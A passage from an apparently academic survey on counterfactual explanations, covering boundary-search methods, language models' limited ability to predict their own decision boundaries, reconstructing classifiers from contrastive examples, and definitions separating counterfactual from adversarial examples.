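When they succeeded, all three methods found points with almost equal probabilities for the two labels. DeepDIG succeeded more often because its two endpoints are so close together that the path between them seldom enters the region of a third label. Karimi and colleagues also compared the images by eye. DeepDIG's digits looked like digits, while the other methods produced overlapping images of trousers and pullovers. However, DeepDIG's cars and birds lost their colours.

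They then used the generated points to measure how complicated each boundary was. For one measure, they drew straight lines between pairs of boundary points and counted how often the label changed along them. For digits and clothing, the label changed about twice as often for convolutional networks, which are designed for images, as for simpler fully connected ones. The convolutional networks were also slightly more accurate, so a simpler boundary did not mean better performance. Of the boundaries between 0 and other digits in one digit network, the one with 9 was the most complicated and the one with 5 was the simplest.

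Karimi and colleagues also trained a separate linear classifier on the networks' internal representations. It was over 99 per cent accurate on ordinary test images but only 37 to 83 per cent accurate on the boundary points, which were labelled with the class they came from. Lower accuracy is unsurprising on points that the network itself can hardly assign to one class. But Karimi and colleagues also attribute it to the points having a different distribution from the original data, even though they look real to a person.

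### Where each method stops

The next table shows the methods' results on the worked case, starting from (1, 1), where the score is −3. It omits DeepDIG because that method's result depends on what its autoencoders learn.

| Method | Result | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty search, target 0, λ = 1 | (1.35, 1.46) | 0.58 | −0.12 |
| Penalty search, target 0.1, λ = 2 | (1.36, 1.49) | 0.61 | 0.04 |
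| DeepFool | (1.37, 1.49) | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Bisection towards (4, 1) | (2.00, 1.00) | 1.00 | about 0 |
| Nearest real input with the other label | (2.00, 2.00) | 1.41 | 4 |

Bisection and DeepDIG suit mapping the boundary because they can place a point on it as precisely as the user wants. But a point on the boundary doesn't show a change of label, so a user who needs a contrastive example can use the last point that bisection found on the other side of the boundary from the original input. DeepFool gives a contrastive example directly, along with a good estimate of the distance to the boundary. A retrieved example gives little information about where the boundary is, but it is a real case. Some other methods search with a generative model to stay close to the data, and others have people write the changes by hand.

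### Asking a language model

A language model acts as a classifier when a user prompts it to choose between fixed labels. The user can also ask it which change to the input would have altered its answer. This requires no search, but the model has to predict its own response to an input it has not yet classified.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested how well models do this. They built three tasks small enough to try every possible input. In the income task, the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 from their age and level of education. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there were 1,920 possible inputs. The other two tasks, on house prices and heart disease, used four features each.

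Seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, classified every input. From these labels, the researchers could find the closest contrastive example to each input for each model. They then asked each model to revise each input so that the model's answer would change, and looked up the label the model had already given the revised input. The test did not depend on whether the model's original answer was correct.

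The models usually succeeded in changing their own label. On the income task, an average of 97.14 per cent of their generated examples got the intended new label. But the changes were much larger than necessary. Mayne and colleagues measured distance by expressing each feature's change as a fraction of its range and averaging these fractions, so the greatest possible distance is 1. o3's examples were farther from the original input than the closest contrastive example by 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, 46 per cent of its answers were the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. That answer is almost certain to get the new label, but it reveals very little about where the boundary lies.

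Mayne and colleagues then asked the models for the smallest change that would alter the answer, and explained how they would measure its size. Average validity on the income task fell to 36.30 per cent, ranging from about 10 per cent for two DeepSeek models to 67 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Most of the changes were now too small to alter the answer. The changes that did work were close to the smallest possible, partly because a very small change works only when the input is already near the boundary. Across all three tasks, the models found a closest contrastive example 14.9 per cent of the time, up from 2.89 per cent with the first prompt.

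Difficulty with arithmetic doesn't explain these failures. When the researchers asked which of four houses was closest to a given one, o3 was right every time and two DeepSeek reasoning models were right at least 98 per cent of the time. An unstable boundary is not a good explanation either, at least for Llama 3.3 on the income task, where 91.4 per cent of the failed examples failed under all 50 rewordings of the classification prompt.

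Another explanation may be that the models do not try to predict their own answers. In 30 samples of one DeepSeek model's written reasoning, the researchers found no explicit attempt to do so, and the model often described the boundary as if it were another model's. Telling it to predict its own answer for at least five candidates raised its validity on house prices only from 21.44 to 23.34 per cent.

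All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and later studies have tested related abilities without repeating the complete enumeration. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten older open models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences. Larger models' edits changed the models' own labels more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link with general ability, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, while Kalyvas and colleagues' smallest had about one billion. When asked to identify the key evidence before editing, models made smaller edits but changed the label less often, which resembles the trade-off in the tabular tasks.

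Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested 18 models on a wider set of questions about their own behaviour, including requests for an edit that would change their answer. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a school mathematics problem. Adding a short misleading statement changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini's in all ten, though both had predicted no change. Training on such questions improved three families of open models overall, with some improvement on types of question not used in training. Zeng and colleagues do not take this as evidence that the models gained special access to their own workings.

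Other kinds of self-explanation are more informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, classify cases such as patients and employees and explain their answers. Other models then predicted how each model would classify a similar real case. Seeing the explanation eliminated 11 to 37 per cent of the predictors' errors, although 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations misled every predictor. A model's explanation can therefore help predict its answers even if the model can't identify exactly where its answer would change.

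*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models overwhelmingly fail to estimate what they would have decided in a different situation, and proposes letting them run the altered case on a fresh copy of themselves instead of guessing. A model with that access could test each proposed change before offering it, or use bisection to find where its label changes.

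## How well a set of contrastive examples reproduces the boundary

One way to test how much a set of contrastive examples reveals about a boundary is to build a copy of the classifier from them and measure the copy's fidelity, which is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same label as the original. Fidelity does not measure whether those labels are correct, so a perfect copy of the loan classifier would repeat its mistake of counting pets in an applicant's favour.

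Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, work out how a copy's fidelity to the original classifier grows with the number of examples. They measure fidelity both on points spread evenly over the input space and on real cases held back from training. The two results can differ because a copy may be accurate where real inputs occur and poor elsewhere. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) similarly notes that the score of a copy fitted around a single input depends on where the test inputs lie.

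### A tangent plane from each example

Dissanayake and Dutta prove that the shortest path from an input to any smooth boundary meets the boundary at a right angle, as it does when the boundary is flat. Let *w* be the closest contrastive example to an input *x*, treated as lying exactly on the boundary. No part of the boundary can lie inside the ball centered on *x* that just reaches *w*, because that part would be closer to *x* than *w* is. The boundary therefore touches the ball at *w* without entering it.

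Two smooth surfaces that touch in this way have the same tangent plane at the point of contact, since they would cross if one were tilted relative to the other. The ball's tangent plane is perpendicular to its radius, which here is the line from *x* to *w*, so that line is also perpendicular to the boundary.

A single pair of inputs gives a point on the boundary and the direction perpendicular to it there, which together determine the tangent plane. The pair also shows that the classifier gives every input inside the ball the same label as *x*.

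An example that is only nearly the closest can give a badly tilted plane. In the earlier search for an oval boundary from (3, 2), DeepFool reached the oval at a point only about 6 per cent further away than the closest one. But the line to that point meets the oval about 37 degrees off perpendicular, so treating the point as the closest would tilt the estimated tangent by the same angle.

How much a closest example reveals also depends on the distance measure. One closest example determines a flat boundary under Euclidean distance, but Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, show that it may not under Manhattan distance. The points at a fixed Manhattan distance from an input form a diamond, and a flat boundary can touch its corner at many different angles. For the earlier score 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 10, the closest example to (1, 1)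 is (1, 1.75). This shows that the second weight is at least as large as the first, but not how much larger. With *p* features, Otto and colleagues' method needs *p* + 1 closest examples to find the boundary. Explanations that change few features can therefore reveal less about the boundary's direction.

Otto and colleagues also consider robust contrastive examples, which keep their new label under any further change up to a fixed size. These lie some distance past the boundary, and the method then needs an ordinary label query for each one, which doubles the total number of queries.

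### Enclosing a convex region

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a ball but not a crescent. If the inputs that a classifier approves form a convex region, that region lies on one side of every plane tangent to its boundary. A copy can approve exactly the inputs that are on the same side of all *n* planes as the region. These inputs form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, which encloses the original region. The copy wrongly approves inputs in the gaps between the flat faces and the curved boundary, but it never rejects an input that the classifier approves.

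For a disc in two dimensions, four evenly spaced tangent lines form a square whose area is 27 per cent larger than the disc's. With eight lines the excess is 5.5 per cent, and with 16 it is 1.3 per cent. As the number of lines grows, each doubling cuts the excess to about a quarter.

*From Circles to Convex Bodies* (Hoehner, 2025) explains why adding flat faces reduces the error more slowly in higher dimensions. The boundary of a *d*-dimensional region has *d* − 1 dimensions. If *n* flat faces approximate it, each covers a patch whose width is proportional to *n* to the power −1/(*d* − 1). The gap between a curved surface and its tangent plane grows as the square of the distance from the point of contact, so the error is proportional to *n* to the power −2/(*d* − 1).

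Böröczky and Reitzner (2004), in *Approximation of smooth convex bodies by random circumscribed polytopes*, studied the volume of the polytope formed by planes that touch a region at random points. Dissanayake and Dutta apply their result to classifiers. They scale every feature to run from 0 to 1, so the input space is a cube of volume 1. If the test inputs are spread evenly over this cube, the expected share the copy misclassifies is the expected volume of the gaps. For large *n*, expected fidelity is therefore below 1 by an amount proportional to *n* to the power −2/(*d* − 1).

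Halving this error requires 2 to the power (*d* − 1)/2 times as many examples:

| Number of features (*d*) | Increase in examples needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 2 times |
| 11 | 32 times |
| 21 | 1,024 times |
| 784 (an MNIST digit) | more than 10¹¹⁷ times |

For a 784-pixel image, doubling the number of examples would reduce the error by less than 0.2 per cent of its current value. Choosing the examples more carefully would only reduce it by a constant factor. Hoehner explains that the error has the same exponent for the best possible polytope as for a random one, even though the best polytopes have more faces where the boundary curves sharply.

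The result requires the approved region to be convex, its boundary to curve smoothly, and every example to be exactly the closest one. The queries must also be random and independent, and the examples they return must be able to land anywhere on the boundary. Convexity is the most restrictive condition, and Dissanayake and Dutta acknowledge that few classifiers satisfy it. If the boundary curves inwards in some places and outwards in others, a tangent plane can cut through the approved region, and the copy would then reject inputs it should approve.

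The method can also work when the rejected region is the convex one, but it needs denser queries. The shortest paths from inside a ball to its surface spread apart, so the examples are farther apart than the queries, whereas paths from outside converge and bring the examples closer together.

In Dissanayake and Dutta's experiments, the error fell faster than this rate. This held for boundaries that were parts of spheres, which are especially hard to approximate with flat faces, and for neural networks trained on two of the real datasets described below. The sphere results are consistent with the theorem, which describes what happens as the number of examples grows without limit. The theorem doesn't cover the neural networks, because their boundaries need not be convex and the copies were also networks, which aren't limited to tangent planes. The rate is therefore a poor guide to the error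 with a few hundred examples.

Knowing the boundary's general form can greatly reduce the number of contrastive examples needed to copy it. Suppose a lender approves applicants whenever each feature is between a lower and an upper limit, so the approved region is a box. Mansouri and colleagues show that two closest contrastive examples under Manhattan distance determine the boundary, however many features there are. The learner queries two opposite corners of the input space, and each query returns the nearest corner of the box.

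A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, which divides the input space into boxes. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) gives a method for copying a tree so that the copy agrees with the original on every possible input. The method queries the centre of a region and requests the closest contrastive example within that region. The example reveals a threshold, so the method splits the region there and repeats the process on each part until no part contains a contrastive example. The number of queries can be very large. If six features each have ten intervals and the labels alternate like the squares of a chessboard, there are a million boxes, and each needs a query.

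### A guarantee for ReLU networks

Networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, are among those with boundaries made of flat pieces. The pieces can join at any angle, so these boundaries are usually not convex. Dissanayake and Dutta handle them by dividing the input cube into a grid of small cells. They assume that the boundary is flat within each cell it crosses, which is nearly true if the cells are small enough. One closest example in a cell then gives all of the boundary in that cell. The probability that *n* random queries produce an example in every crossed cell is at least

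1 − *k*(1 − *v*)ⁿ

Here *k* is the number of cells that the boundary crosses. Each of these cells has a catchment, the set of inputs whose closest contrastive example lies in that cell, and *v* is the volume of the smallest catchment. Because the cube has a volume of 1, *v* is the probability that a random query lands in that catchment, and the probability that all *n* queries miss it is (1 − *v*)ⁿ. Every other catchment is at least as large, so the probability that at least one cell has no example is at most *k*(1 − *v*)ⁿ.

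For example, if a square is divided into a 10 × 10 grid and a straight boundary crosses it from left to right, about halfway up, the boundary passes through ten cells. The catchment of each cell is its column of the grid, so *k* is 10 and *v* is 0.1, and the guarantee reaches 95 per cent after 51 queries. In ten dimensions, the same kind of boundary crosses a billion cells, each with a catchment of one billionth of the volume, and the same guarantee takes about 24 billion queries. This is far more than necessary, because a single example determines a flat boundary. The formula gives such a high number because it treats each cell separately, even when the pieces of boundary in different cells line up.

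A more convoluted boundary crosses more cells and has smaller catchments, both of which increase the number of queries needed. Dissanayake and Dutta have no way to calculate *k* and *v* exactly for a trained network. The formula therefore shows what makes a network hard to copy, but an auditor can't use it to work out how many examples to collect.

The guarantee also requires the exact closest examples, which most search methods do not provide. Further requirements can make the exact problem very hard. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) reports that finding robust or plausible counterfactual explanations for combinations of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

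Dissanayake and Dutta give a limit on how far the copy's scores can differ from the original's when the examples are only close to the boundary. Suppose the two scores match at every example, every point on the boundary is within 0.05 of an example, and neither score changes by more than 2 per unit of distance. Then the scores on the boundary differ by at most 0.2. The original's score there is 0.5, so the copy's is between 0.3 and 0.7. The copy's own boundary could still be some distance from the original's if the copy's score changes slowly. In experiments, classifiers whose scores could change more steeply were harder to copy.

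Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, give an upper bound on the distance between the original model's boundary and a copy's. If the copy matches the original on both an input and its contrastive example, both boundaries must cross the line segment between those two points, so the crossings are no further apart than the points are. If each pair is at most α apart and every point on either boundary is within β of one of that boundary's crossings, then no point on one boundary is more than α + β from the other boundary.

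This proof relies heavily on the condition on β, which applies to the copy's boundary too. The proof therefore assumes that the copy has no stray pieces of boundary far from the examples. A copy can match the original on every pair and still have such pieces.

### Examples from one side only

Organisations that explain their decisions usually explain only the unfavourable ones. A lender may tell rejected applicants what would have led to approval, but it has little reason to tell approved applicants what would have led to rejection, so the contrastive examples all start from the rejected side of the boundary.

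One-sided examples reduce each catchment to its rejected part. In the 10 × 10 grid, this roughly halves *v* and raises the number of queries from 51 to 104. For a flat boundary, one query is enough if every input can receive a contrastive example, but with one-sided examples the learner must first query an input that the classifier rejects. If the classifier rejects 30 per cent of inputs, ten random queries have a 97 per cent chance of including a rejected input.

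One-sided examples also cause problems when the copy treats them as ordinary training points. Suppose inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, and the classifier approves those of at least 0.5. Someone queries 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which the classifier rejects, and 0.8 and 0.9, which it approves. The closest contrastive example to each rejected input is 0.5, with the label "approve". A copy that places its threshold as far as possible from both classes puts it at 0.4, halfway between 0.3 and 0.5, so it wrongly approves inputs from 0.4 up to 0.5.

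Without the contrastive examples, the threshold would have been 0.55, halfway between 0.3 and 0.8, and the error would have been half as large. This problem, called decision boundary shift, arises because training tends to keep the boundary away from the points of both classes, while a contrastive example marks a place where the boundary should be. If 0.8 and 0.9 also had contrastive examples, these would lie just below 0.5 with the label "reject", and the copy's threshold would be almost exactly right.

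Dissanayake and Dutta correct the shift with counterfactual clamping, which penalises the copy during training if it gives a contrastive example a score below 0.5, but not if the score is higher. In the example, training on the ordinary points alone would put the threshold at 0.55, so the contrastive example at input 0.5 would score too low. The penalty moves the threshold back to 0.5.

The penalty applies only to scores below 0.5 because many search methods return examples well past the boundary, which should score higher. When the researchers also penalised scores above 0.5, the copies were less faithful. They suggest that this pulled the boundary too far into the approved region.

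Clamping doesn't make up for all the missing information. In one test with 200 queries on home-loan data, copies made by clamping with one-sided examples had 92 per cent fidelity on test data, compared with 98 per cent for copies made with contrastive examples from both sides. The second set of copies was also trained on more points, which may explain part of the difference.

### Fidelity on real data

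Dissanayake and Dutta tested clamping on four tabular datasets, which cover whether people earn more than $50,000 (Adult Income), whether criminal defendants reoffend (COMPAS), whether credit card customers in Taiwan default (DCCC), and whether borrowers repay credit secured on a home (HELOC). For each dataset, they trained a small neural network and queried it with 400 real records. They received its label for every record and a contrastive example for each one it rejected.

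The table compares copies that treated contrastive examples as ordinary training points with copies that used clamping. All the copies had the same architecture as the original, and the figures are averages over 100 repetitions.

| Dataset | Test data, ordinary points | Test data, clamping | Evenly spread inputs, ordinary points | Evenly spread inputs, clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 91% | 94% | 84% | 91% |
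| COMPAS | 92% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| DCCC | 89% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| HELOC | 91% | 96% | 92% | 94% |

When the copies had an extra layer, clamping still gave 94 to 97 per cent fidelity on test data, so knowing the exact architecture made little difference.

These figures are higher than the theory for convex regions might suggest, but they don't show that the boundaries matched closely everywhere. A copy whose boundary is slightly wrong can still label most inputs correctly, because only inputs between the two boundaries get different labels. The table also doesn't show how much the contrastive examples helped, because both kinds of copy used them. Measuring that would require a comparison with copies trained only on ordinary labelled inputs.

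Hamman and colleagues compared two ways of training small language classifiers to imitate larger ones, a process called distillation. Both used between 8 and 512 examples. The first used only real texts, while the second replaced half of them with contrastive examples. The researchers made these by prompting GPT-4o for small edits to real texts and checking that each edit changed the larger model's label.

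With eight examples from a set of film reviews, using contrastive examples raised the small model's accuracy from 71.4 to 83.5 per cent. With 512 examples, accuracy was almost the same with contrastive examples (91.3 per cent) as with real texts alone (91.7 per cent). Most of the gains on other datasets also came with 64 examples or fewer. Hamman and colleagues measured accuracy against the correct labels, so these results are only indirect evidence of how well the contrastive examples reproduce the boundary.

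The researchers explain the gains using logistic regression, a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum into a probability *p*. How much information an example gives about the weights depends partly on *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at the boundary, where *p* is 0.5, and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. This explanation relies on the copy being trained on the larger model's probabilities as well as its labels. When the researchers removed these probabilities from training, the contrastive examples helped much less.

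*COFFEQA* (2026) later extends the approach to models that answer questions about a text. It reports that when there are few examples, real examples near the larger model's boundary can make distillation considerably worse, and it adds contrastive examples to give the smaller model more guidance near that boundary.

### Realistic examples and fidelity

The closest contrastive example may not look like real data, so many methods search for more realistic ones. This could reduce fidelity, because realistic examples are often further past the boundary. Dissanayake and Dutta tested this by using clamping to copy a HELOC classifier with examples from each of six methods.

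| Method | Test data, 100 queries | Test data, 200 queries | Evenly spread inputs, 200 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest, Euclidean distance | 95% | 96% | 95% |
| Closest, Manhattan distance | 95% | 96% | 95% |
| DiCE, with some features fixed | 94% | 95% | 94% |
| Nearest real input | 95% | 96% | 95% |
| ROAR, for robust examples | 92% | 95% | 92% |
| C-CHVAE, a generative method | 80% | 82% | 78% |

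The nearest real inputs were as useful as the closest examples, even though they often lay well inside the approved region. Clamping may partly explain this, since it does not require an example to be exactly on the boundary. When the copies instead treated the examples as ordinary training points, the nearest real inputs gave slightly higher fidelity on test data for 200 queries, at 94 per cent compared with 93 per cent for the closest examples under Euclidean distance.

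C-CHVAE is also designed to produce realistic examples, but its copies had much lower fidelity. On evenly spread inputs, their fidelity fell from 89 to 78 per cent when the number of queries rose from 100 to 200. This suggests that the examples were misleading, because merely uninformative ones should not have lowered fidelity so much.

Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes*, using Adult Income and a different way of building the copy. With 500 queries, fidelity was 96 per cent for closest examples, 97 per cent for nearest real inputs and 83 per cent for C-CHVAE. They say C-CHVAE did worse because generative models generally perform less well on tabular data. With 300 queries, fidelity fell to 89 per cent for nearest real inputs but only to 93 per cent for closest examples.

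Realistic examples therefore don't always reduce fidelity, at least for small classifiers of tabular data. Any loss depends on the method used to generate them and the number of queries. Someone who wants realistic examples that are informative about the boundary could start with real inputs, and check any generative method by measuring the fidelity of a copy of the classifier built from its examples.

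## How contrastive examples differ from adversarial examples

The same program can generate counterfactual explanations of a classifier and adversarial examples that fool it, because both require an input that is as close as possible to the original but gets a different label. Researchers therefore disagree about whether the two are different things. The distinction matters to a lender that uses such a program to tell rejected applicants what changes would get them approved, because those changes may be either useful advice or instructions for cheating.

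### One problem with two names

Wachter and colleagues regard DeepFool's results as counterfactual explanations, calling the output of such an attack "a counterfactual by a different name". If the attack and the explanation use the same distance measure, the smallest change that alters the label leads to the closest possible world with a different label. The overlap is also convenient because attack researchers had already developed fast search methods for very large networks.

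Besides objecting that most attacks change too many features, Wachter and colleagues also worry that the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, and so may not show a possible world.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept the equivalence and reject both reservations. They cite an attack by Su and colleagues that usually makes a network give a wrong label by changing a single pixel. No change could involve fewer pixels, yet this one explains nothing. They also point out that altered images have fooled classifiers even after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera, so such images are possible. Freiesleben notes that poor printing or a different camera can make an attack fail, but Browne and Swift's point only requires that some attacks succeed.

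Browne and Swift distinguish contrastive from adversarial examples by what the changed features mean to people, since mathematically both are lists of numbers. If a hiring decision would have been different for an applicant of another gender, that explains the decision, even if it is also a reason to disregard the decision. It doesn't help anyone to be told that a picture would not have been labelled "building" if one pixel had been redder.

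On this view, explaining image classifiers requires meaningful features inside the network. Browne and Swift imagine changing a label from "building" to "car" by raising the activation of a hidden unit that responds to hubcaps from 0.32 to 0.87. They acknowledge that units with such clear meanings seem to be the exception. For example, one known unit responds to cats, foxes and cars.

This account explains well why some contrastive examples are easier to understand than others, but it doesn't identify the ones that fool a classifier. People know what a pet is, but adding two pets still makes the lender's classifier approve an applicant who would default. Freiesleben similarly notes that researchers have attacked tabular classifiers by asking experts which features are irrelevant and then changing those. Browne and Swift could rightly reply that the pet example still explains the rejection,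 but then whether a change is meaningful is a separate question from whether the new label is correct.

### Purpose and size

Other researchers distinguish contrastive and adversarial examples by purpose. Freiesleben cites Verma and colleagues, who say that an attack should be imperceptible, while an explanation should change few features, stay close to real data and suggest something a person could do. People must be able to see what changed for an explanation to be useful, but changes that everybody notices will often make an attack fail. These different aims lead to different distance measures and constraints, and so to different results.

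Freiesleben objects that the aims overlap. An applicant might want a counterfactual explanation in order to deceive the lender, and an attacker might want realistic inputs because they attract less attention. A definition should also not depend on who is using the object. Suppose a lender and a fraudster run separate searches and both find the applicant with €28,000 and three pets. If the definition depends on purpose, the same applicant is an explanation for the lender and an attack for the fraudster. Some words do work this way, since a kitchen knife is a weapon only when someone uses it as one, but neither the lender nor the fraudster would learn from such a definition whether the classifier's new label is correct.

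In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) explicitly depart from Freiesleben's view and distinguish adversarial from contrastive examples by the size of the change. During a search for a contrastive example, they treat the intermediate points as adversarial examples as long as no feature has changed by more than a fixed limit. They then use the most heavily changed of these points to train the classifier to resist attacks. This required little extra computation and made their classifiers more robust.

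Defining adversarial examples by the size of the change is useful for training because nobody has to label the new points, but it is a poor definition. An intermediate point can be close to the original input and still get the same label from the classifier. A small change can also be a correct reason for a new label, as when one more euro brings an applicant's income from €28,999 to a €29,000 threshold. Some attacks are also large and obvious, such as a sticker that makes image classifiers label a picture as a toaster.

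### Freiesleben's definitions

Freiesleben separates the two concepts by correctness and, to a lesser extent, by closeness. Let *f*(*x*) be the classifier's label for *x*, and let ε be a limit on distance.

- An alternative to *x* is any input *x′* for which *f*(*x′*) differs from *f*(*x*).
- An ε-alternative is an alternative less than ε away from *x*.
- A counterfactual is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from *x*.
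- An input is misclassified if it has a correct label and the classifier gives it a different one.
- An adversarial is an ε-alternative that is misclassified.

Freiesleben calls a contrastive example an ε-alternative, where ε sets how close it must be to the original input, and calls the closest one a counterfactual. A counterfactual explanation presents a counterfactual in a way that a person can understand, and an adversarial example depicts what Freiesleben calls an adversarial.

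An adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual need not be. Freiesleben also allows adversarial examples to be further from the original input, because an attack with a slightly larger change still works. Attackers may prefer a larger change, since inputs further past the decision boundary are more likely to be misclassified by other models too. Freiesleben considers this difference in distance less important than the difference in labelling. A counterfactual that is slightly further away than necessary may still be useful as an explanation, but an attack fails if the input is classified correctly.

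Under these definitions, an adversarial example need not be a counterfactual. Suppose the lender's search considers only whole numbers of pets and counts a difference of one pet or €1,000 as 1 unit. The closest approved applicant is 1 unit from the original, earns €29,000 and has one pet, and the approval is correct. The applicant with €28,000 and three pets is 2 units away, so is an adversarial example if ε is 2.5 but not if it is 1.5. This applicant is not a counterfactual in either case, because the first is closer.

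Requiring a counterfactual to be the closest contrastive example would exclude many published counterfactual explanations, because many search methods don't guarantee the closest result. Freiesleben also states that a counterfactual exists whenever an alternative does, but a continuous model may have no closest contrastive example. It is therefore more practical to treat closeness as a matter of degree and use correctness to identify adversarial examples.

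Freiesleben does not require the classifier to label the original input correctly, so a classifier that misclassifies a 3 as a 5 and then a slightly altered version as an 8 counts as "fooled" by the alteration, even though it was already wrong.

### A classifier that makes no mistakes

Freiesleben defends the distinction with a thought experiment about an image classifier that gives the correct label to every image that has one. A search that starts from a 3 might return a contrastive example, such as a similar-looking 9 that the classifier labels 9. But no altered image can fool this classifier, so it has no adversarial examples, and the two concepts can't be the same.

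The classifier doesn't have to be realistic, because one conceivable case is enough to refute a claim that two concepts are identical. The argument does assume that an adversarial example must be misclassified, and not every definition requires this. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, identify three definitions in the literature. If *c*(*x*) is the correct label for *x*, then a nearby input *x′* is adversarial when:

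- *f*(*x′*) differs from *f*(*x*), under the prediction-change definition;
- *f*(*x′*) differs from *c*(*x*), under the corrupted-instance definition;
- *f*(*x′*) differs from *c*(*x′*), under the error-region definition.

Under the error-region definition, a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples at any distance, as Freiesleben argues. The 9 would be adversarial under the other two definitions because the classifier did not label it 3.

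The next table applies these definitions to the five search results in the loan example, assuming all five are close enough to the original applicant, whom the classifier correctly rejected.

| Result | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region | Freiesleben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: correctly rejected | no | no | no | no |
| C: approved with 1.4 pets | yes | yes | undefined | no |
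| D: wrongly approved | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| E: wrongly rejected | no | no | yes | no |
| F: correctly approved | yes | yes | no | no |

Freiesleben's definition requires both that the prediction change and that the input lie in the error region, so only D meets it. The table also shows a gap in Browne and Swift's argument. They describe adversarial examples as inputs that make a network misclassify, but the formula for which their equivalence holds requires only that the label change.

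Diochnos and colleagues show that the choice of definition can greatly affect how robust a classifier appears. Their inputs are random rows of zeros and ones, and the correct label is positive if certain positions all contain ones. Suppose the correct label depends on four positions but the classifier checks 20. On average, it takes about ten changes to alter the classifier's label, but no more than five to reach an input that it gets wrong. If the correct label instead depends on the same 20 positions that the classifier checks, it still takes about ten changes to alter the classifier's label, but no number of changes can make it wrong. They recommend the error-region definition for general use.

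The error-region definition is hard to apply because it needs correct labels for inputs outside the training set, whereas the corrupted-instance definition needs only the original input's correct label (*On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, 2019). *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) uses the corrupted-instance definition because altered inputs usually have no recorded labels.

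The definitions agree if the classifier is right about the original input and small changes never alter the correct label. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) therefore suggests that the corrupted-instance definition may suit classes separated by a wide margin, and the error-region definition may be better when much of the data lies near the boundary. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) considers the extreme case of an attacker who can change an input in any way. The best classifier under the corrupted-instance definition then gives every input the same label, while the best one under the error-region definition is the correct classifier. A search for contrastive examples is likely to find inputs on which the definitions disagree, because it looks for places where the label changes.

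### Inputs without a correct label

Freiesleben's perfect classifier is perfect only on inputs that have a correct label. It can label other inputs in any way, so a search might not return anything as informative as a 9 that resembles a 3. Suppose a lender's classifier is right about every real applicant but approves anyone with a fractional number of pets. A search from the applicant with €28,000 and one pet could then return the same applicant with 1.001 pets. Under Freiesleben's definition this is not an adversarial example, because there is no fact about whether such a person would repay, so the classifier has made no mistake. The contrastive example is still uninformative, because it shows nothing about how the lender treats real people.

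Tramèr and colleagues' "garbage class" would give such inputs a correct label. The applicant with 1.001 pets would then be an adversarial example, because the classifier should have neither approved nor rejected them. But a classifier that can only approve or reject could never label every input correctly.

Researchers also use the terms differently. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) says that a search which leaves the data distribution produces an adversarial example instead of a counterfactual explanation. Under Freiesleben's definitions, an example can be outside the distribution without being adversarial, or adversarial without being outside the distribution, as results C and D show.

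Browne and Swift conclude that loan decisions have no independent correct answer. Anyone can check the claim "this digit is a 6" against the digit, but when a bank refuses a loan, its decision determines what happens. If they are right, a loan classifier could never misclassify anyone and would have no adversarial examples. Yet one of Freiesleben's examples of an attack is an applicant who gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has.

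The problem largely disappears if the correct label refers to the prediction behind the decision. The bank's decision about a loan doesn't determine whether the applicant would repay it. The bank rarely finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so the correct label may exist without anyone knowing it. Some decisions rest on contested judgements, such as who most deserves a university place. If there is no fact about the right answer, misclassification can't be used to distinguish adversarial examples from other contrastive examples.

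Freiesleben acknowledges that correct labels are often expensive or unknown, and suggests using causal knowledge instead. A change would count as adversarial if it altered the classifier's label through features that have no causal effect on the outcome. Pets don't affect repayment in the loan example, so the applicant with three pets would count as an adversarial example even if nobody knew whether they would repay. The test requires at least some knowledge of what causes the outcome. Freiesleben doubts that causal models can describe individual pixels well, and suggests applying them to larger features such as objects.

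### How closely the methods agree

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared methods designed to explain classifiers with methods designed to attack them. They paired the penalised search of Wachter and colleagues with DeepFool and an attack by Carlini and Wagner. They also paired C-CHVAE with the natural adversarial example attack (NAE), since both use a generative model to search.

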